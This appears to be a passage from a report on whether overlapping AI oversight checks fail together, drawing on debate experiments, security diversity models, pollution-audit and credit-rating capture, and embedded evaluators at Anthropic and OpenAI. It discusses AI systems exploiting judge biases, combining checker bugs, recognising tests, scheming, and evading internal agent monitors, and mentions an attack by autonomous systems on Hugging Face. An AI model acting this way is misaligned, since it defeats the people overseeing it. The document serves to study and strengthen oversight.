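The experiment supports the crosses for AI feedback under capability and judging, and the failure occurred without a sudden jump in ability. Debate has the same two crosses but held up better, a difference the crosses don't show. Debate also needed a 150-word limit on critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

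Dung and Mai were unsure about the cost of debate, partly because they knew of no highly capable general model trained with it. Kenton and colleagues show that such training is possible, at least for mathematics. Their training was slower because half of each batch trained the critic and they cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability.

Dung and Mai also suggest that debate could become cheaper if AI judges replaced people, but this may lose some of the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

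Other work gives reasons for caution about debate even when it is feasible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of several forms of oversight. Debate did best, but all of them worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. The dash for deception also needs qualifying, because *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debater conveys.

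The best test of representation engineering is *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025), by a team that includes Mai. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on insecure code and bad advice, and during training added an activation pattern associated with "evil" answers. Because the pattern was already present, training put less pressure on the model itself to change in that direction. Broad misalignment fell by 96.6% on average, which supports the dash for emergent misalignment.

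In a small test, adding the "evil" pattern stopped a model with three billion parameters from improving at school mathematics when it was trained with rewards for its answers. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the pattern, but stayed at 66% with the pattern at low strength and fell to 38% at the strength the researchers had used against misalignment. The method did not harm learning on the harmless tasks taught by example, so the harm seems to depend on the kind of training.

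Adding 5% of carefully chosen ordinary examples to the training data was a simpler remedy and worked almost as well. It reduced broad misalignment by 94.3%, so developers may be able to deal with this weakness inside the usual pipeline. Representation engineering can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that changing a model's activations can make it broadly misaligned.

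### Could an intelligent adversary make the weaknesses coincide?

A more basic objection is that correlations between failures measured under ordinary conditions are a poor guide when an intelligent adversary is looking for a way past the checks. The adversary may be able to exploit two weaknesses together every time, even if they rarely coincide by accident. This adversary might be a person attacking the system or, if alignment has failed, the AI system itself.

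The model of difficulty functions makes the objection precise. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply it to two programs that look for intrusions into a computer network. If P(x) is the probability that the next attack is of type x, and θA(x) and θB(x) are the probabilities that each program misses it, then:

probability that both miss the next attack = Σ P(x)·θA(x)·θB(x)

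Attackers choose P(x), whereas nobody does when faults are accidental. If they know enough, they can use only the attack x for which θA(x)·θB(x) is largest.

At the shop, a reader and a comparison with last year's prices can each miss 30% of honest errors and together miss 9%, as independent checks would. But someone who wants to overcharge can choose a plausible price for a new product. The comparison never catches such prices and the reader misses half of them, so the overcharge has a 50% chance of getting through, even though neither check has become worse.

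This can happen without any intention to deceive. The model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment found the judge's weaknesses because training rewarded answers that the judge accepted. A search can also combine unrelated weaknesses. For example, the invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined the bugs in two Lean checkers.

### Why different checks still make an attack harder

Littlewood and Strigini reply that attackers are uncertain too. They may not know which defences a system has or where they are weak, so probability is still useful for describing their chances of success. Separate defences can also multiply an attacker's work. The internet's address system relies on 13 groups of root servers, which Littlewood and Strigini treat as 13 servers. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each needs about 13 times the effort of attacking one, but an attacker who finds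 a flaw common to all of them needs hardly any more effort than for one.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated how much more effort an attacker needs when a motor controller's three encrypted channels have separate keys. The controller follows the majority, so an attacker must control two channels to forge a command. That requires finding two keys if each channel has its own, but only one if they share a key.

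Let τ be the attacker's effort as a fraction of the work needed to try every possible key for one channel. The chance of finding one key is τ. Each key is equally likely to turn up at any point in its search, so for τ up to 1, the chance of finding two keys one after the other is about τ²/2. The attacker's effort then compares as follows:

| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with a shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
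|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | about 10 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | about 3 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 times |

Requiring different keys adds the most protection when the attacker can search only a small part of the possibilities. If one key is already easy to find, requiring another at most doubles the attacker's effort, so diversity adds much less to weak defences than to strong ones.

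The calculation also assumes that attackers can tell when they have found the first key. If they could only tell whether both keys were right, and each key had a thousand possibilities, they would need up to a million attempts instead of two thousand.

An AI system in training may get much more help than that, because the reward shows how well each attempt did. So the reply is weaker when the check also supplies the training reward than when the system has never trained against it. Secrecy is also limited, because researchers publish most alignment methods and a model may have learned about them from the papers.

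Additional layers can create new risks. Gashi and colleagues consider the possibility that an encryption product has a hidden flaw known to attackers. Suppose one of the five products on the market has such a flaw. If the designer picks one product at random for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that an attacker can forge commands. If the designer uses three different products, an attacker can't use the flaw to control the two channels needed to forge commands, but the chance that an attacker can read messages on at least one channel rises from 20% to 60%. More layers help prevent harms that require several layers to fail, but may increase harms that require only one to fail.

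Attackers control the mix of attacks, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each kind of attack instead of relying on an average. Dung and Mai's table similarly has a separate column for each condition. The most worrying column is generalisation, where six of the seven methods have a cross and adding debate to representation engineering would not help.

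## What happens when the checked party chooses and pays the checker?

A company that hires its own checker may not need to find a weakness in the check, as an attacker would, because it can reward lenient checkers and replace strict ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited party hired the auditor in every market for outside audits they knew of.

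### Routes of capture

The checked party can influence a checker in several ways:

- Fees: it pays more for a favourable result, or pays only for one.
- Future work: it decides whether to hire the checker again.
- Access: it controls the sites, records or staff that the checker needs to see, as AI developers do when outsiders test unreleased models.
- Career: it may later employ the people who do the checking.
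- Loyalty: after years of working together, the checker comes to see problems as the checked party does.
- Information: it supplies the data or analysis on which the checker relies.

Acemoglu, in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, shows that a monitor may collude without a secret deal if it expects to profit from a continuing relationship and the party it monitors can credibly threaten those profits. A flat fee paid in advance therefore does not protect against capture when the auditor hopes for next year's contract.

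There is less evidence than commonly assumed that the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators lenient. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) cites research in which only a small share of regulators' staff sought or found jobs in the industry they regulated. Sympathy for the industry was common among junior and middle-ranking staff, and may matter more than job offers.

In Agrell and Gautier's model, a government pays a regulator to assess a firm. A good assessment is expensive, and the firm offers the regulator a less accurate one for free. The regulator passes it on to the government and saves the cost of producing its own, while the firm keeps more of its profits because the government knows less about it. This requires no threats or bribes, and the government cannot tell who produced the assessment.

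For example, the US workplace safety regulator relied on industry consultants to estimate the cost of a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics. The consultants estimated $1 billion, but companies spent between $228 million and $278 million.

### Why a second captured checker adds little

Suppose each factory inspector misses 10% of faults through honest error, independently of the others. The company also wants to hide 5% of the faults, and any inspector it pays will not report those.

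| Inspectors | Faults that pass |
|---|---|
| One, paid by the company | 14.5% |
| Two, both paid by the company | 6.0% |
| Three, all paid by the company | 5.1% |
| Two, only one paid by the company | 1.5% |

Extra inspectors on the company's payroll catch more of the honest errors, but the share of faults that pass can never fall below 5%. Ten such inspectors catch no more of the faults that the company wants to hide than one inspector does. When there are two inspectors, changing who pays one of them cuts the faults that pass by about three-quarters, even though neither becomes more skilled.

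Two inspectors who are paid by and answer to different people can still fail together for other reasons. For example, both may rely on the company's own measurements, so an error in those measurements could mislead them both.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no plant could use the same audit firm for more than three years running.

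These safeguards did not work well. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the state regulator, the researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they judged subject to these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform lasted two years and had four parts:

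- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

As a second check, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same technology, but they had different incentives.

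The colleges also visited plants under the old system near the end of the second year, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
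| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported particulate levels above the limit at only 7% of plants, while the colleges found them at 59%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but reported readings still clustered just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors were still inventing figures.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant was in the reformed system. Lack of skill cannot explain why the same firm reported differently under the two systems, so much of the false reporting must have come from the incentives.

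The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the extreme readings were genuine, partly because those plants had a record of violations.

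### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system received all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the colleges' visits, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. And a randomly assigned auditor could not have done the work for less than it cost.

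The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system, after falling during the first year. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but anything else that changed for the reformed plants at the same time could also explain the jump.

There is also tentative evidence that the visits improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants too.

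The Gujarat results therefore support changing who chooses, pays and monitors auditors together, but they do not show that a central fund would have worked by itself. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Can two corruptible auditors watch each other?

A regulator worried about collusion could hire someone to check the colleges, but that person might take bribes too. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, look for a way to deter collusion when every available auditor is corruptible.

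Suppose a plant gains £100 if nobody reports its excess pollution. It can offer a single auditor up to £100 to keep quiet, so the regulator would have to pay as much for an honest report. Kofman and Lawarrée propose sending two auditors at the same time, each of whom learns the truth and can prove it, and rewarding either one for exposing the other.

If the reports differ, the honest auditor receives £60 and the liar suffers a penalty as bad as losing £60. The plant can afford bribes of £50 each. The auditors then gain or lose these amounts:

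| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the truth | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +£60, B: −£10 |
| A lies | A: −£10, B: +£60 | A: +£50, B: +£50 |

Each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. To keep both quiet, the plant would have to offer each at least £60, or £120 in total, which is more than it gains. Two auditors who are open to the same bribe can therefore be worth much more than one, provided that each profits from exposing the other.

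The reward must exceed the bribe. If it were only £40, neither auditor would give up a £50 bribe to expose the other, so both might lie. The auditors must also be unable to make a deal with each other, since both would earn more by lying together. Kofman and Lawarrée note that such deals are more likely when the same people meet repeatedly.

Sending two auditors every time is expensive. Suppose instead that the regulator sends a second auditor only half the time, after the first reports no problem, and raises the reward to £90. If the auditors never know who went first, each will accept a bribe of about £30, which is less than the £67 or so that the plant can afford. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because auditors who expect everyone to take the bribe don't expect to be exposed.

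Kofman and Lawarrée found that the regulator can prevent this by sometimes telling an auditor that a colleague has already been to the plant. That auditor knows the colleague lied and can collect £90 by reporting it. Suppose the regulator gives this information on half of the repeat visits, without telling the plant, and the penalty for lying is as bad as losing £220. An auditor who is told nothing will then want at least £62 to lie, but the plant will pay at most £60.

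In Gujarat, the colleges always knew that an auditor had visited the plant before them. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the regulator can then rule out collusion only if the reward exceeds the plant's whole gain. The Gujarat reform therefore depended on the colleges being harder to corrupt than the auditors, which may be true for two years but might not stay true over twenty.

### An honest outsider who knows less

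The problem is easier when one of the auditors cannot be bribed. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company with internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The company uses the external auditors at random.

The outsider can be useful even with much poorer information than an internal auditor. Suppose the internal auditor always knows whether the plant is breaking the limit, while the outsider visits a quarter of the time and discovers the truth on 60% of those visits. The outsider alone would then expose 15% of violations.

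A weak outside check can make a strong internal auditor honest, but only if the auditor has enough to lose. If the plant pays a bribe, it has an 85% chance of keeping its £100, so it will offer at most £85. If exposure costs the auditor £600 in lost income, the 15% chance of exposure makes the expected loss from lying £90, so the auditor refuses the bribe and reports every violation. If exposure costs only £500, the expected loss is £75, so the bribe succeeds and 85% of violations stay hidden.

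Higher fines for the plant can make bribery more likely. Kofman and Lawarree show that a harsher punishment for the manager also raises the bribe he is willing to pay. If the plant faces a £50 fine whenever anyone reports a violation, the most it will pay as a bribe rises from £85 to £127.50, and the threat of losing £600 no longer keeps the internal auditor honest.

Punishing the auditor may not be enough either. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a company that cannot commit in advance to paying for audits. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless to such a company, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. This gives the company a reason to want independent external auditors.

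### Splitting a regulator in two

Dividing the work so that no regulator knows everything also makes capture harder. Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's freedom to do the firm favours.

Suppose a firm gains £100 by hiding two facts, but only £30 by hiding one of them, because revealing the other gives most of the secret away. A single regulator who knows both facts can charge the firm up to £100 to stay silent. If two regulators each know one fact, and each expects the other to be honest, neither can charge more than £30. The government can then keep each of them honest by offering a reward of £31 for honesty.

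The calculation changes if the regulators cooperate. They can share the £100, and £31 is no longer enough. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, calls the assumption that separate regulators will not collude the "major weakness" of such arguments, since several regulators who colluded perfectly would be no better than one. The government can make collusion harder by giving the regulators different information, because people find it harder to agree on a deal when they do not know what the other side knows. Laffont also warns against having regulators supervise each other, because this makes it easy to trade favours.

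This weakness matters most where capture is worst. Laffont reports that developing countries generally have more to gain from separating regulators, but that preventing collusion between the regulators also costs more there.

Splitting the work can also help honest but self-interested regulators look harder. Laffont describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which a government can reward investigators only according to the final decision. An investigator who has found a good argument for a project has no reason to look for one against it, since finding one could stop the project and lose them the reward. Giving the two searches to different people solves this. For example, a finance ministry can look for reasons not to spend on projects that other ministries want to build.

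### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

A rating agency grades a bond by how likely its issuer is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both came to depend on issuers as customers. Moody's began charging them in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Using Moody's as a benchmark helps rule out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose because bonds in general had become safer.

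In a 2011 summary of the research, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P or the issuer had more at stake.

The two agencies' incentives had become more alike, so their agreement after 1974 may have been weaker evidence than before. An investor who saw them agree more often might still have felt more confident in their ratings.

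### The costs of distance

Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The paper's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information.

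Both effects could be present. S&P's ratings rose for the bonds where pressure was likely to be strongest, but private information may also be most valuable for risky bonds. The rise is therefore good evidence that who pays affects the ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate.

Later evidence suggests that a long relationship with a rating agency can raise a firm's rating without the firm being safer. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors also paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. If the agencies had merely learned that these firms were safer, the firms should have defaulted less.

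Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors should perhaps stay with a client for more than a year, even if someone other than the client assigns them, because they need time to learn the client's accounts. Longer assignments preserve that knowledge but give auditors more time to become loyal to the client.

Changing who pays the checker leaves its other conflicts of interest in place. Paying a rating agency from a central fund, for example, would not remove the influence of its owners. Two investors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies important to those investors more favourably than S&P did. The gap was wider for larger and longer-held investments.

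Investors who pay for ratings may not want strict ones either. Some institutions must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high yield also has a high rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Issuers want high ratings for these bonds too, so adding an investor-paid agency to an issuer-paid one would give little protection against inflating them.

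## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI?

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, usually choose their outside evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Fees matter less here, because some evaluators refuse payment from the companies. But only the companies can give evaluators the access they need to unreleased models and internal records.

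The companies also check their own models, but their safety staff may own shares, want promotion or worry that a delay will help a rival. An outside evaluator is most useful when it is free of these pressures, so the test for each arrangement is whether the same pressure could bias both checks.

### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, the planning of laboratory work and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

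Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside sees it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs. A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose early in development, so nobody could have caught it with such tests.

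After details of the attack came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement for outside evaluation on 15 October, beginning with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It listed what evaluators need, including expertise and independence; for example, they should not own shares in the company. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

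Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto their reports.

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" to run the companies' models. Anthropic can therefore still withhold access to its models, even though it pays METR no fee. METR also needs this access for the regular industry-wide assessments that METR (2025) proposed in partnership with the companies.

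Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

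Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have more authority, because a bank cannot send them away. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

METR's record so far is more encouraging than you would expect from Gyges's argument. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, then an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. On 5 November it published two more documents about the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had good reason to want a favourable verdict.

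METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. This is only one case, though, and nobody outside can tell whether METR softened other findings.

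### What Anthropic redacted

The other document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

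Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the same details that show how far AI is speeding up research would also help a rival copy the methods. Even a company acting in good faith will therefore tend to remove the evidence that matters most. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, so readers must rely on METR's judgement.

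The problem is smaller for other questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders cannot tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one if evaluators publish only a verdict. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other scientists check the reasoning, so a company gains less by choosing a lenient evaluator. By that standard, METR's November assessment gives a good account of what is missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

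### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them | Six people for four months |
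| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training with rewards | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can protect the public if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It can also let OpenAI release a model before anyone reads the criticism.

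Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms for an outside evaluator. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask to see more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

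Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because Apollo's argument for working inside companies is largely about what models do before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. How much this helps depends on whether the committee can resist commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the foundation kept full control over such safety decisions, but sees early warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight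 is falling short.

The agreements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* mention no fees between OpenAI and either Apollo or Goodfire. He considers all four organisations good choices, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. That may be very useful, but it makes Goodfire more like an extra member of the internal team than an outside check on it.

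### Who can talk to whom

Employees often know about undocumented problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

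Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some of these rules have sound reasons behind them, since an employee may be mistaken and it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement than to a rumour.

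Under these rules, the same pressure can still weaken both checks. An employee who fears for her career may not report a problem to her manager, and she may be just as reluctant to tell Apollo if OpenAI will know about the conversation. Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but this helps only if the employee spoke to Apollo.

### Do the outsiders ask different questions?

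The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, test those claims with independent methods, or add expertise the company lacks. Confirmation guards against misreported results, but it is the least likely of the three to reveal a fault that the company's own method missed.

Apollo Research's work for OpenAI will mostly assess claims about whether training gave models a reason to undermine control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These assessments complement OpenAI's safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the two organisations have already worked together to test methods meant to prevent scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that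 developers do not want. Apollo therefore knows OpenAI's models well, but it may share some of OpenAI's assumptions about how scheming would appear.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests for deception would detect a deceptive model, which is further from OpenAI's own question of whether a model is deceptive.

METR has already shown that testing a monitoring system can expose its gaps. In an earlier exercise, two researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. The researchers also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most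 capable models.

Outside evaluators still get much of their evidence from the companies they evaluate. When METR (2025) reviewed a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that its assessment depended on. If Anthropic had been mistaken about one of those assumptions, both reviews could have reached the same wrong conclusion. Evaluators who work inside the company reduce this risk because they can look for evidence themselves, but only in the systems they can see.

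Cotra argues that no company has made public safety claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. An evaluator who only verifies a company's claims cannot find a danger the company never mentioned. She would rather outsiders investigate their own hypotheses, as scientists do. METR's work on the training run at OpenAI comes closest to this, because METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

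GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assessments deal with alignment and monitoring. None focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, although the attack on Hugging Face shows why they matter. OpenAI also did not ask any of the evaluators to judge whether its managers were right to train or release a model.

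GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months of evaluation fall well short of that, so a company under pressure to release a model could wait until the evaluators had left.

Even a fully independent evaluator can make honest mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The company and the evaluator may rely on the same poor test.

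### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the 19-page document and finds gaps in how it deals with most kinds of conflict:

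| Subject | What AEF-1 covers | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Control | Organisational or financial control by the developer | Does not expressly bar control by a competitor |
| Ownership | Disclosure of certain shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Too lenient on the interests of relatives, friends and colleagues |
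| Funding | Financial control by the developer | Lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
| Future access | No effective safeguard, in his view | An evaluator may soften a report to win the next invitation |

The employment gap is the easiest to fix. The AEF-1 checklist asks about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator could leave a company one week and assess it the next without having to report the old job under that question. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

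Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question about whether any of its staff worked there at the same time. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so readers could take the talks into account. The checklist didn't require METR to disclose them, so an evaluator with something to hide could have left them out.

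OpenAI's rules for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may cover some of these cases. A common standard would still be safer, because a company has less reason to enforce its own rules when a conflict of interest benefits it.

His objection about competitors is weaker when the aim is to keep checks from failing together. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. The stake could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, which would be unfair and could cause false alarms, but it would not give Goodfire the same reason as OpenAI's staff to overlook a problem.

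A tie to OpenAI itself would be more dangerous. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But an evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company, as an employee with shares does.

Donors can create a similar link if their wealth depends on the value of an AI company, because a damaging report could then hurt both the company's staff and the evaluator's funder. Refusing money from the company does not remove this pressure. METR's long list of donors offers some protection, since no single company or foundation appears to pay for all its work, but several donors could have invested in the same industry. Disclosing donors' large stakes in AI companies would let readers judge the risk.

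Disclosure is least able to solve the problem of future access, because every evaluator who wants to continue has the same conflict of interest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but they had not settled the details when Transluce announced the pilot. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI still has a say over the second. As in Acemoglu's model, OpenAI could influence the first report without making an explicit threat.

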